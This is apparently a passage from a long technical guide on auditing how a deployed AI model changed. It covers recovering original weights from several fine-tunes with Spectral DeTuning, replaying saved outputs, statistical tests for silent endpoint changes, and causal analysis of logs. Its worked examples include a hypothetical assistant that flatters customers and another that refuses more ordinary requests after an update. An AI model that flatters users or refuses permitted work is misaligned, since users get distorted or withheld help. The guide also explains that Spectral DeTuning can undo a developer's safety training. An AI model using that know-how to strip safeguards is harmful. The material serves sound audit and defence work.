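The method can therefore reveal a tendency that the changed model usually suppresses, but not when the model acquired it. The workshop abstract suggests that "fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens". To support that claim about a particular model, an auditor would need to know that the original gave those tokens a higher probability. The same limit applies to *BLOOM-WILT*, which adjusts a model's word choices using the model's own probabilities under a prompt that encourages the suspected behaviour.

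### Recovering the original weights

An auditor who has several fine-tunes of the same original can sometimes calculate the original's weights instead of approximating its behaviour. A single fine-tune is not enough for this.

If three fine-tunes each changed a different row of the original's grid of weights, at least two of them would still agree on every row, and the values they shared would be the original's. With only two fine-tunes, the auditor could see where they differ but not which one had changed. Real adapters usually change every row, so this majority comparison doesn't work on them. However, an adapter of rank r can change the weights only through a combination of r simple patterns, which leaves enough structure for a similar calculation.

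Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, call their method Spectral DeTuning. Each fine-tuned grid Wᵢ equals W + Mᵢ, where W is the unknown original and Mᵢ is that model's low-rank update. The method works on each layer separately:

1. Average the fine-tuned weights to get a first estimate of W.
2. Subtract this estimate from each fine-tune.
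3. Keep only the r largest patterns in each difference, found by singular value decomposition. These are the estimates of the updates.
4. Subtract each estimated update from its fine-tune, and average the results to get a new estimate of W.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops improving.

With five fine-tunes, the first estimate is wrong by the average of the five updates. Subtracting it from the first fine-tune gives:

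W₁ − estimate = 0.8·M₁ − 0.2·(M₂ + M₃ + M₄ + M₅)

The model's own update has four times the weight of any other, so if the updates are similar in size, the largest patterns come mostly from M₁. Removing them takes out most of what is specific to that model, so the next average is closer to W. Horwitz and colleagues also found that it helps to start with fewer than r patterns and add more when progress stalls.

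Two fine-tunes are never enough to identify the original weights W. If the fine-tunes are W + M₁ and W + M₂, where M₁ and M₂ have low rank, then W + M₁ + M₂ fits the data as well as W does, because it differs from the first fine-tune by M₂ and from the second by M₁.

The researchers tested the method on five fine-tunes of the image generator Stable Diffusion, all from a public marketplace. They compared images from the recovered model with images from the true original, using a measure of perceptual difference that gives identical images a score of 0. The recovered model scored 0.009, compared with 0.482 for averaging the five fine-tunes and 0.514 for using one of them as a stand-in. The method also recovered Mistral-7B, either from 12 fine-tunes trained on example conversations or from 8 trained first on such conversations and then on human preferences.

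An auditor without the original can't measure these errors directly, but can measure how well the estimated W and updates reproduce the fine-tunes. In the researchers' tests, this fit had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error. With enough fine-tunes, the auditor could also split them into two groups, recover W from each, and check whether the two estimates agree.

When two models are fine-tuned from the same original using adapters, the difference between their weights has a rank no higher than the sum of the adapters' ranks, whereas models with different originals usually differ at full rank. Horwitz and colleagues used this to infer adapter ranks that they treated as unknown, and got them right in hundreds of combinations. They also used it to identify a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 hidden among fine-tunes of version 1.5.

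When the calculation works, the mismatch almost disappears, and the auditor can compare the changed model with the recovered one nearly as if the original had survived. But the conditions are demanding:

- The auditor needs the weights of several fine-tunes that start from exactly the same model.
- Their developers must have used low-rank adapters. The method does not cover fine-tuning that changes all the weights freely.
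- The ranks can't be too high for the number of models. With six fine-tunes of ranks between 8 and 100, the perceptual error was 0.073.

The calculation also recovers the models' common starting point, which may not be the original that the audit needs. If the company made a dozen departmental models from one assistant, the auditor could recover that assistant. This would help test whether fine-tuning as a whole caused the flattery. But an audit of the latest update needs last month's release, which the other departments' models do not descend from. The recovered weights also don't include the old system prompt and settings.

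Horwitz and colleagues present their method as an attack because it could undo a developer's safety training, and in 2024 they knew of no defence against it. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed one, which removes the largest patterns from the original's weights before release and supplies them through adapters that only authorised devices can unlock. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Spectral DeTuning's error stayed high even when it had many of the protected adapters. If companies adopt this kind of protection, auditors will need the companies' help to recover an original.

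Merged models sometimes allow a simpler calculation. If a developer averaged models A and B in proportions of 0.6 and 0.4, and B survives, the auditor can recover A as (merged − 0.4·B) / 0.6. This requires knowing the recipe. Bin Adil and Aamir's method can often estimate it by finding the mixture of candidate parents that best matches the merged weights, and in a test against a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. But the method needs samples from the parents, so it can't supply the recipe when one of them is missing. Some merging methods also discard part of each parent's changes, which subtraction can't recover.

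### Retraining a model to resemble its original

Another way to get a substitute is to train the changed model to behave like its ancestor. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* announced two models with published weights. Both were reasoning models that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, and the release did not include the pretrained models they were built from. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published gpt-oss-20b-base, an attempt to make the smaller one behave like a pretrained model again.

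According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), Morris reasoned that if most of the pretrained model's knowledge remained in the weights, a small update might restore its way of writing. He therefore trained a low-rank adapter on about 20,000 ordinary web documents, which took four days on eight GPUs. The adapter had rank 16 and changed only three layers. It had 60,162,048 trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model's total, according to *gpt-oss-20b-base*, the model card he published as jxm.

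The resulting model writes like a pretrained model. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it continued with more quiz questions instead of answering. But it sometimes still replies like a polite chatbot when a prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant, and it can still work through reasoning tasks in OpenAI's original chat format. When critics questioned what he had recovered, Morris said he was claiming to have only the pretrained model's distribution "with some error", not its weights.

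For an auditor, that error is the mismatch, and nothing in the procedure limits it. Spectral DeTuning solves for weights that satisfy equations the original must also satisfy, but Morris trained his model to predict web text, which many different models can do well. His training may have left some of OpenAI's later training in place, as the chatbot replies suggest. It may also have failed to restore what that later training erased, and it may have added new habits from the web documents.

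Suppose an auditor finds that gpt-oss-20b praises 40 of 100 flawed business plans and Morris's version praises 10. This would not support the claim that OpenAI's later training added the flattery. The real pretrained model might have praised 30, and Morris's web training might have reduced that to 10 by making the model less likely to answer at all.

The reconstruction can still provide evidence about what gpt-oss-20b contains. Morris got the reconstruction to reproduce passages word for word from three of the six copyrighted books he tried. If those passages were long and did not appear in the 20,000 web documents, they are good evidence that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on that text, though they don't show at what stage.

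An auditor could estimate the mismatch by applying the same recipe to assistants whose pretrained versions are public, then measuring how far each reconstruction is from the actual pretrained model. VentureBeat reports that Morris planned to try his approach on Alibaba's Qwen assistants, and Alibaba has published pretrained versions of many Qwen models. If the reconstructions' rates of flattery were within 3 points of the pretrained models' rates, an auditor could cautiously apply that margin to gpt-oss-20b, assuming OpenAI's heavier reasoning training is no harder to undo.

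## Comparing saved old outputs with a model that can still be queried

A company that has lost its original model may still have some of the replies it gave. An auditor who can query the present system can send it the same prompts and compare the new replies with the saved ones. This method, replay, avoids the mismatch that comes with a stand-in, because the saved replies came from the original itself. It has four steps:

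1. Choose prompts from the old records without looking at the replies.
2. Send them to the present system under the old system prompt and settings.
3. Have the same judge score both sets of replies without knowing which is which.
4. Compare the two scores for each prompt.

The first step guards against a false improvement. Suppose the old system refused certain requests half the time, and the auditor takes sample prompts from a folder of complaints about refusals. Every saved reply is a refusal, but if the auditor replayed the prompts, an unchanged system would refuse only about half of them, so refusals would appear to have halved.

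An unchanged model can also appear to have changed if it is queried under different settings from those used for the saved outputs. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) stored four models' replies to five simple prompts that ask for a choice from a fixed set of options. They then queried the same models under altered settings and tested whether the new replies matched the stored ones. Instructions such as "answer in lowercase" or "answer in JSON" made DeepSeek Flash fail the test at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time under minor alterations.

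If the company has rewritten its system prompt, the auditor can replay the saved inputs twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The difference between the two runs is the new prompt's effect on the present model. Any difference between the saved replies and the run with the old prompt must come from something else, such as new weights or software.

### A paired comparison

Suppose customers complain that the system has become less helpful, and the auditor replays 400 ordinary requests. The old system refused 40 of them and the new one refuses 72:

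| | New system refuses | New system answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system refused | 28 | 12 |
| Old system answered | 44 | 316 |

Refusals rose by 32 in 400, or 8 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the 56 requests that the two systems treated differently. If nothing had changed, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, so the auditor would expect about 28 of each. The statistic is:

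(44 − 12)² / (44 + 12) = 1,024 / 56 ≈ 18.3

Chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 50,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is 4.4 to 11.6 points.

An auditor who treated the two sets of replies as unrelated samples, instead of pairing them by request, would get a statistic of only 10.6 and an interval of 3.2 to 12.8 points. Pairing helps because almost any system would refuse some requests, and comparing the two replies to each request removes that variation. Pairing also gives the auditor 44 newly refused requests to read. If 30 of them are about refunds, the company learns much more than it would from the overall rise.

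Vauban's *Behavior Diff Traces* describes software that compares two files of scored replies without needing to load either model. The software matches replies by prompt identifier and calculates the change in each category of request. A company can set it to block a release if, for example, refusals of harmless requests rise by more than 5 points. According to the documentation, the comparison can show only how the new version behaved on the chosen prompts, not what changed inside the model.

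### Scoring both sets with one judge

Old reports often contain scores as well as replies, but if the judge has changed since then, the old scores may not be comparable with new ones. Suppose last year's judge found flattery in 10% of the old system's replies, and this year's judge finds it in 16% of the new system's replies. If this year's judge also finds flattery in 14% of the old replies, then changing the judge accounts for 4 of the 6 points, and the system's rate rose by only 2 points.

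The judge is often another language model, which its provider may update or retire. The auditor should therefore score the old and new replies in one session, in random order and with dates removed. Rescoring requires the text of the old replies, which is optional in Vauban's format and, according to its documentation, usually left out of public reports. If a record contains only "refused: yes", the auditor has to rely on the old judge's score.

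The same judge may make more errors on one set of outputs than on the other. A judge that detects refusals by matching the phrase "I can't help with that" will miss them if the new model uses "Let's talk about something else" instead. Labelling a sample of replies from each model by hand would reveal the difference in error rates.

### Repeated sampling

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a single prompt that switches from an answer to a refusal is weak evidence of change. The auditor can send each prompt to the present system 20 times to estimate its refusal rate, pᵢ for prompt i. The old records usually contain only one reply per prompt, but together those replies can still test whether the old system behaved like the present one:

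z = (old refusals − Σpᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

If the 400 rates add up to 72 and the sum under the root is 25, the present system would refuse about 72 of the prompts in a typical run, with a standard deviation of 5. The old system refused 40, which is 6.4 standard deviations lower, so it almost certainly behaved differently on these prompts.

Sampling the new model repeatedly reduces only the randomness in its own replies. With one saved reply per prompt, the auditor still can't tell whether the old system always refused a particular request or refused it one time in three. For a claim about customers' requests in general, replaying more prompts helps more than collecting extra replies to the same ones.

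### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

The choice of prompts and scoring rules can matter more than any of this, as a well-known dispute shows. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI still offered both versions, so the researchers did not have to rely on saved replies. In July 2023 they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of its answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%. Some news outlets reported that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

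In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published on AI Snake Oil, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that they found no evidence of lost capability. They argued that a chatbot gets its capabilities from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat, while fine-tuning heavily affects its behaviour. Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model responds to a prompt without removing the underlying ability. They concluded that GPT-4 responded differently to certain prompts, and that users needed slightly different prompts to use the same abilities.

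The prime-number results fit this explanation. The final version of the study tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. In June it called almost every number composite, so it got 499 of the composites right but only about 12 of the primes. Its June accuracy would therefore have been 2.4% on a test of primes alone and 99.8% on a test of composites alone. If GPT-4 identified 97.6% of these primes in March, as in the July report, it got only about 70% of the composites right, and a test of composites alone would have shown a large improvement.

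The prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's replies averaged 638 characters in March and 4 in June, enough for little more than "[No]". When Chen and colleagues did not ask for reasoning, accuracy fell about 9 points, from 59.6% to 51.0%, compared with 33 points when they did. Most of the larger drop therefore probably came from GPT-4 no longer writing out the steps. GPT-3.5 improved on the same test, from 49.6% to 76.2%. In March it tended to answer "No" before working through the problem, and in June it did the work first.

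The code test had a similar weakness. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, the researchers checked whether the code ran, but not whether it worked correctly. The final version of the study describes a stricter measure that also requires the code to pass tests, and reports that both models made more formatting mistakes in June. Correct code can fail to run because the model has put an explanation around it.

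Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that these tests did not measure ability. But a developer whose software ran GPT-4's replies directly had a real problem in June, even if the model could still do the task with another prompt. The results support the claim that GPT-4's behaviour changed on these tasks. To claim that it had lost an ability, the researchers would have needed to try several reasonable prompts on each version and compare the best results. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

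An auditor of the customer-service model could make the prime-number mistake by testing only prompts from customers who have their facts wrong, because a model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score. The replayed prompts should also include customers who are right. Suppose the new system corrects 90% of mistaken customers, up from 60%, but also contradicts 40% of customers who are right, up from 5%. It would be wrong to call this system more honest, because it has become more argumentative. It also helps to word each question in several ways and to score the content of a reply separately from its format.

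### What cannot be replayed

Replay works best when each record is a single question and answer. In a longer conversation, the customer's second message responds to the old system's first reply. If the old system asked "Which invoice do you mean?" and the customer wrote "The March one", that message makes no sense when the new system has explained both invoices instead of asking.

The auditor can avoid this by giving the new system the old conversation up to some point and asking for only the next reply. This keeps the comparison paired, but it measures how the new system continues a conversation that the old one began. If the old system flattered the customer three times, the new one may copy the pattern even if it would not have started flattering the customer itself. The auditor can also have another language model play the customer. These conversations make sense, but part of any difference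 from the saved ones may arise because the saved ones involved real customers. The auditor can't measure how large that part is, because doing so would require running the simulated customer with the old system, which is no longer available.

Agents, which use tools such as search engines or databases, are even harder to audit from saved outputs. A log may show that the old agent looked up order 1182 and received its delivery date. The auditor can supply that saved result if the new agent makes the same request, but if it looks up the customer's whole account instead, the log contains no result to return. Even if the new agent has a 90% chance of repeating the old one's choice at each step, it would follow the recorded path to the end in only about 35% of ten-step tasks.

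For coding tasks, the auditor may be able to restore the old files, let the new agent work freely, and compare the finished results. Live websites and customer accounts usually can't be restored. In those cases, the auditor can still compare the agents' first actions, before their paths separate, but should report the result as a finding about first actions, not whole tasks.

### Testing for any change at all

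Replay measures a behaviour that the auditor chose in advance. Sometimes an auditor first needs to know whether the system changed at all, or when. Researchers have developed several tests for this, which differ mainly in what someone must have saved from the old system.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare two sets of texts by features such as word count and emotional tone. They asked models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each feature. For word count, the test finds the length at which the share of shorter texts differs most between the two sets. If 40% of the old texts and 25% of the new ones have fewer than 100 words, and the gap is smaller at every other length, the statistic is 0.15.

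To test sensitivity, the researchers mixed texts from two OpenAI models and varied the proportions. With 22,000 texts in each set, comparing word counts usually revealed a difference of 2 percentage points in the share written by the newer model. With 11,000 texts, the difference had to be 3 points. This was a fairly easy case, because the newer model's texts were more than two and a half times as long on average. The method can also detect a new system prompt. When the researchers added a line telling Llama 3 to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", the average tone of 3,000 book reviews became clearly more negative. Oddly, the tone shifted the same way when the line said "brightest and happiest" instead.

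An earlier test needs far fewer replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts from each system. They measure the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate:

distance = (average similarity of two old replies) + (average similarity of two new replies) − 2 × (average similarity of an old reply and a new one)

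If the three averages are 20, 18 and 15 tokens, the distance is 20 + 18 − 2 × 15 = 8. To check whether that is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle the old and new replies together, split them at random many times and recalculate the distance for each split. This test needs no further replies from the old system.

With a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking a median of 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. The test prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia text, but they also revealed fine-tuning on computer code. So prompts for detecting a change don't have to concern the subject that changed, though measuring flattery still requires prompts that give the model a chance to flatter.

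In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models against the weights Meta had published, and found differences at 11 of them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later used the same test on unofficial resellers of commercial models. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the right model, because the test covers only the replies it compares.

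Log-probability tracking, the method that Chauvin and colleagues used to monitor 189 endpoints, replaces whole replies with the scores for the first token after the prompt "x". For each token, the auditor averages its log-probability over the old requests and over the new ones. The statistic is the average absolute difference between them:

S = average over tokens of |old average − new average|

If "It" moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and "The" from −1.90 to −1.70, S is 0.16. The auditor has to average scores over repeated requests because an unchanged model returns slightly different scores for identical requests. As in the previous test, the auditor reshuffles the old and new measurements to see how large S would be by chance.

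In tests on small modifications of five open models, this method distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. Fine-tuning with adapters was harder to detect because it changed the weights much less in the same number of steps. The method works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints did.

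*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method searches for "border inputs", prompts for which the model scores two possible first tokens almost equally. At temperature zero a model should always pick the highest-scoring token, but when two scores are this close, tiny variations in the computation can change which token it picks. Almost any change to the weights separates the scores enough that the model gives the same token every time.

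The statistic is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. If the old system answered "Yes" and "The" half the time each and the new one always answers "The", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. For single-step fine-tuning, the test had an AUC of 0.87. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they searched.

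Miao and colleagues offer another test, which uses multiple-choice prompts. For each prompt, they use a chi-squared test to compare how often each answer appears in the old and new replies, then combine the results across prompts. In simulations, the method could also estimate what share of requests a provider was sending to a different model. With 50 replies per prompt, the typical error was about 6 percentage points when half the requests went to the other model.

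The next table compares what each test requires and the smallest change it has been shown to detect. Yearly costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Test | Saved from the old system | Cost | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text features | 11,000 to 22,000 short texts | Generating as many new texts | A shift of 2 to 3 points in the share of texts from another model |
| Reply similarity | About 250 replies of up to 50 tokens | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year | One pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples |
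| Log-probabilities | First-token scores from 10 or more identical requests | $0.14 a year | One step of fine-tuning |
| Border inputs | 50 one-token replies to each of 5 selected prompts | $2.20 a year | One step of fine-tuning |
| Multiple-choice prompts | 1,000 replies to each of 5 prompts | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | A different model, sometimes from the same family |

The cheapest tests, which use log-probabilities or border inputs, are the least useful to an auditor who arrives after the change. Ordinary logs rarely contain log-probabilities, and nobody can search for a model's border inputs once the model is gone. Tests that compare text features or reply similarity need only text, but the old and new replies should answer the same prompts. Otherwise the test may detect a change in what customers ask about.

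A positive result also doesn't show whether the change matters. Log-probability tracking can detect one step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation, even though that step is unlikely to alter anything a customer would notice. These tests are most useful for finding when a system changed, so that the auditor knows which old prompts to replay.

### Why the endpoint study could not name a cause

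To monitor the 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues compared each endpoint's latest 24 hourly responses with the 24 before them. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Even with this strict rule, the 37 suspected changes described earlier amount to about one per endpoint every 14 months. At Fireworks, the rate was 2.2 a year.

The researchers could not confirm any of the 37 or identify a cause. None of the providers they asked gave details, and a change to any part of the served system can shift the first token's scores. Occasionally the pattern suggests a cause. At one endpoint run by Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the researchers suspect a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

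In the border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Two other changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect a similar replacement of a DeepSeek model that Together AI had announced a few days earlier. An auditor who finds a sudden shift should therefore look for a changelog entry or ask the provider for its deployment records from that date.

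## Comparing old logs with new logs when neither model can be queried

If the company has retired both versions of its model, the auditor has only logs of what customers asked and how each version replied. The auditor can't replay requests through either version, and nobody chose the logged requests to make the two periods comparable. Averages computed from the logs can therefore differ between the periods even if the system didn't change.

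Suppose the customer-service system resolves 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, both before and after an update. Before the update, 80% of requests are easy. Then the company publishes a help page that answers many simple questions, and the share of easy requests falls to 50%. Overall success falls by 12 points:

- before: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%
- after: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found a similar effect in pull requests, which are proposed code changes, on GitHub. On seven days in July and August 2026, pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a merge rate 2.6 points higher than those made with Claude Fable 5, which scores better on coding benchmarks. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, the gap was 0.9 points, which chance could explain.

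### Other reasons for logs to differ

Users adapt to a new model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of that improvement, and the other 49% came from people writing different prompts. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) found something similar in chat logs, where users began experimenting with their phrasing again after moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

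An auditor with only logs can't run old prompts through the new model, so they can't tell how much of a change in results comes from the model handling the same prompts differently and how much comes from users sending different prompts. If an update led customers to write clearer requests, the update caused the better results, but those results don't show that the model handles the same request any better.

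The rest of the served system may also have changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) uses "silent update" to mean a change in behaviour that a company does not publicly link to a named version and date, including a change to a safety classifier that leaves the weights alone. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports the answers several chatbots gave to the same questions every day. Mistral's move to a new chatbot interface in September 2026 was poorly documented, and users saw little more than a renamed option, but the answers became more cautious. On five of eight measures, the result for every day after the switch fell outside the range of daily results before it.

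Changes in logging can look like changes in use. Hua could identify the model only when a pull request's description named it, which was true of about 1% of merged pull requests made with the programming tool Claude Code. That share fell while Fable 5 was unavailable, so a weekly count of pull requests that named a model would have fallen even if developers had worked as usual. Hua therefore did not use that count to measure the effect of losing Fable 5. The total number of pull requests from the same developers showed no slowdown.

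The scoring may also change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines reviewers' scores for 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. The raw scores barely changed between March and August, but a stricter reviewer had joined in May. He scored the agent 0.79 standard deviations lower than his colleague did on interviews from the same batches. After adjusting for this difference, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. They could make the adjustment only because the two reviewers' batches overlapped.

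As in replay, even an unchanged judge may make more errors on one version's replies, so the auditor needs hand-labelled samples from both periods. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that using labels from the old version alone can make comparisons less accurate. Correcting language-model judges with error rates measured on the old version raised the error in comparisons between successive versions of coding agents from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

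### When complaints decide what is kept

Some companies keep a conversation only if the customer complains. Suppose the system flatters customers in 500 of every 10,000 conversations in both the old and new periods. At first, customers complain about 50 of those 500 conversations and 190 others, so flattery appears in 21% of the log. Then a news story makes people more alert to flattery, and they complain about 150 of the 500 and the same number of others as before. Flattery now appears in 44% of the log, although the true rate is still 5%.

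Updates themselves can prompt complaints. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found that Reddit posts reacting to model changes jumped when OpenAI released GPT-5, while posts sharing creative work fell. If staff used such posts to decide which conversations to save, the old and new logs would contain different kinds of conversation.

The auditor can correct for selection if the company also kept a known, random share of the other conversations. If it saved every conversation with a complaint and a random 1% of the rest, the auditor counts each one from the rest as 100. If it saved only conversations with complaints, the log contains no information about the rest, and reweighting can't correct for that.

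### Standardisation

To deal with a changing mix of tasks, the auditor can sort requests into types, compare the two periods within each type, and combine the differences using the same weights for both periods:

standardised change = sum over types of weight × (new success rate − old success rate)

In the opening example, success did not change for easy or hard requests, so the standardised change is zero whatever the weights.

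The weights matter when some types improve and others get worse. Suppose success rises by 4 points on easy requests and falls by 6 on hard ones. With the old mix of 80% easy requests, the overall change is +2 points. With the new mix of 50%, it is −1. The auditor should state which mix the figure uses, because the old mix shows how the update would have affected last year's customers and the new mix shows how it affects today's.

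Standardisation assumes that requests of one type are equally difficult in both periods. If the new help page answers the simplest easy questions, the remaining easy requests are harder than before, and the system will appear to have got worse at them. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer conversations in each category. Comparing the same customers before and after removes lasting differences between customers, but not changes in what each customer asks for.

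The logs also have to record the task. In the interview study, the share of interviews for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% between March and May. Zhang and Esposito could not standardise for this change, because the recordings did not identify the job.

If a type of request appears in only one period, the auditor has nothing to compare it with and can limit the claim to the types that appear in both.

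### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series compares the new logs with the trend in the old ones. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend it for changes that began at a clearly defined time. They also tell analysts to decide beforehand what kind of effect to look for, such as a sudden jump or a change of slope. In their *Corrigendum to* the tutorial, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) give the equation as:

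Y = β0 + β1·T + β2·X + β3·(T − T0)·X

Y is the outcome at time T, T0 is the date of the change, and X is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. β0 is the starting level, β1 is the trend before the change, β2 is the jump at the change, and β3 is the change in slope.

Suppose the rate of flattery is 10% in week 0 and rises by 0.2 percentage points a week. The trend predicts 14% in week 20, when the company updates the model, but the logged rate is 18%, so the jump, β2, is 4 points. The rate then keeps rising at its old pace. An auditor who compared the average for the 20 weeks before the update with the average for the 20 weeks after it would report a rise of 8 points, 4 of which come from the earlier trend.

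Results in neighbouring weeks tend to be alike, so 40 weekly figures contain less information than 40 independent ones. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* explains that the analysis usually needs to adjust for this.

The date of the update has to come from a changelog or some other source independent of the outcome being tested. If the auditor dates the update to the week in which complaints rose most, they will find a jump there even if complaints vary only by chance. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) criticises a study for a related mistake. The study looked at whether researchers write more papers once they adopt language models, and dated each person's adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts. The comment reproduced the apparent rise in output with random flags,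 and again with data from before ChatGPT existed.

The auditor can test the method by repeating the comparison with several false, earlier update dates. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) used this test to study changes in scientific writing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In AI papers, the rise in em dash use around the false date of January 2021 was half as large as the rise around the real date. The writing was therefore already changing before the release, but the change was largest around the real date in 19 of 20 comparisons across all the features and collections of papers tested.

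False dates help less if the system was unstable just before the update. In the study of daily chatbot answers, Claude Opus 5 gave unusual answers on five of the nine days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. An auditor would struggle to tell whether a shift on the release date came from the update or from the same instability.

An interrupted time series also can't separate two changes made on the same day. On April 12 the company behind the interviewing agent introduced a new voice model, rewrote the software that selects the agent's speech, and rewrote much of its prompt, so a jump on that date couldn't be attributed to the new model alone. An event close to the date of a change can cause the same problem. When Hua compared pull requests from the weeks before and after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a separate fault in Claude Code affected both the old model and the new one during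 the second week.

### Difference-in-differences

A comparison stream can help if the other events affected it too. Suppose success in customer service falls from 80% to 68% after the update. Over the same weeks, success in sales, where the company did not change the model, falls from 60% to 54%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(68 − 80) − (54 − 60) = −12 − (−6) = −6 points

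This is correct if success in customer service would also have fallen by 6 points without the update. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. The auditor can check whether the two streams moved together in earlier months, but can't observe what would have happened to customer service without the update.

The result also depends on whether the auditor measures change in points or in proportions. Sales lost 6 points, a tenth of its starting rate. If customer service would also have lost a tenth without the update, it would have fallen from 80% to 72%, leaving only 4 points for the update to explain. The auditor should choose a scale before seeing the result, and ideally report both.

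*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this design to measure how much a language model memorises a text by training on it. A model gets better at predicting most text as training continues, including text it never sees. The researchers therefore measure how much the model improves on a batch of texts, starting just before it trains on them, and subtract its improvement on held-out texts over the same period. If the log-probability rises by 12 for the trained texts and by 9 for the held-out texts, the estimated memorisation is 3.

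Lesci and colleagues applied this method to Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, and found that larger models memorised more and for longer. Parallel trends is a reasonable assumption here because the developers shuffled the training texts, so one batch should resemble another. Nothing guarantees parallel trends between a company's sales and customer-service conversations. Lesci and colleagues also assume that training on a text has no effect before it happens. An auditor of logs must similarly assume that an update has no effect before its release, which would be false if the company announced it early and customers saved their difficult requests for it. The method needs checkpoints, so an auditor with only logs can use its design but can't repeat the measurement.

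Hua's main analysis uses logs. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 was an increase of 1.4 percentage points in the share of pull requests merged within seven days, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

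The design is unusually strong because the developers lost the model and then got it back. Any other cause would have to affect only the Fable 5 users, start on June 12 and end on July 1. The evidence for parallel trends is weaker. The two groups' merge rates did not clearly diverge in the two weeks before the release, but the confidence intervals for those weeks are more than 12 points wide, so a difference larger than the estimated effect could have gone undetected.

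Using merges as the outcome also limits the conclusion. The Fable 5 users already had 93% of their pull requests merged before the model came out, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% of their own, so a merge shows only that the developer considered the work finished. The result makes a large effect on merging unlikely, but does not show that the two models write equally good code. Speed and usage limits may also have differed between the models, so Hua describes the estimate as the effect of access to Fable 5.

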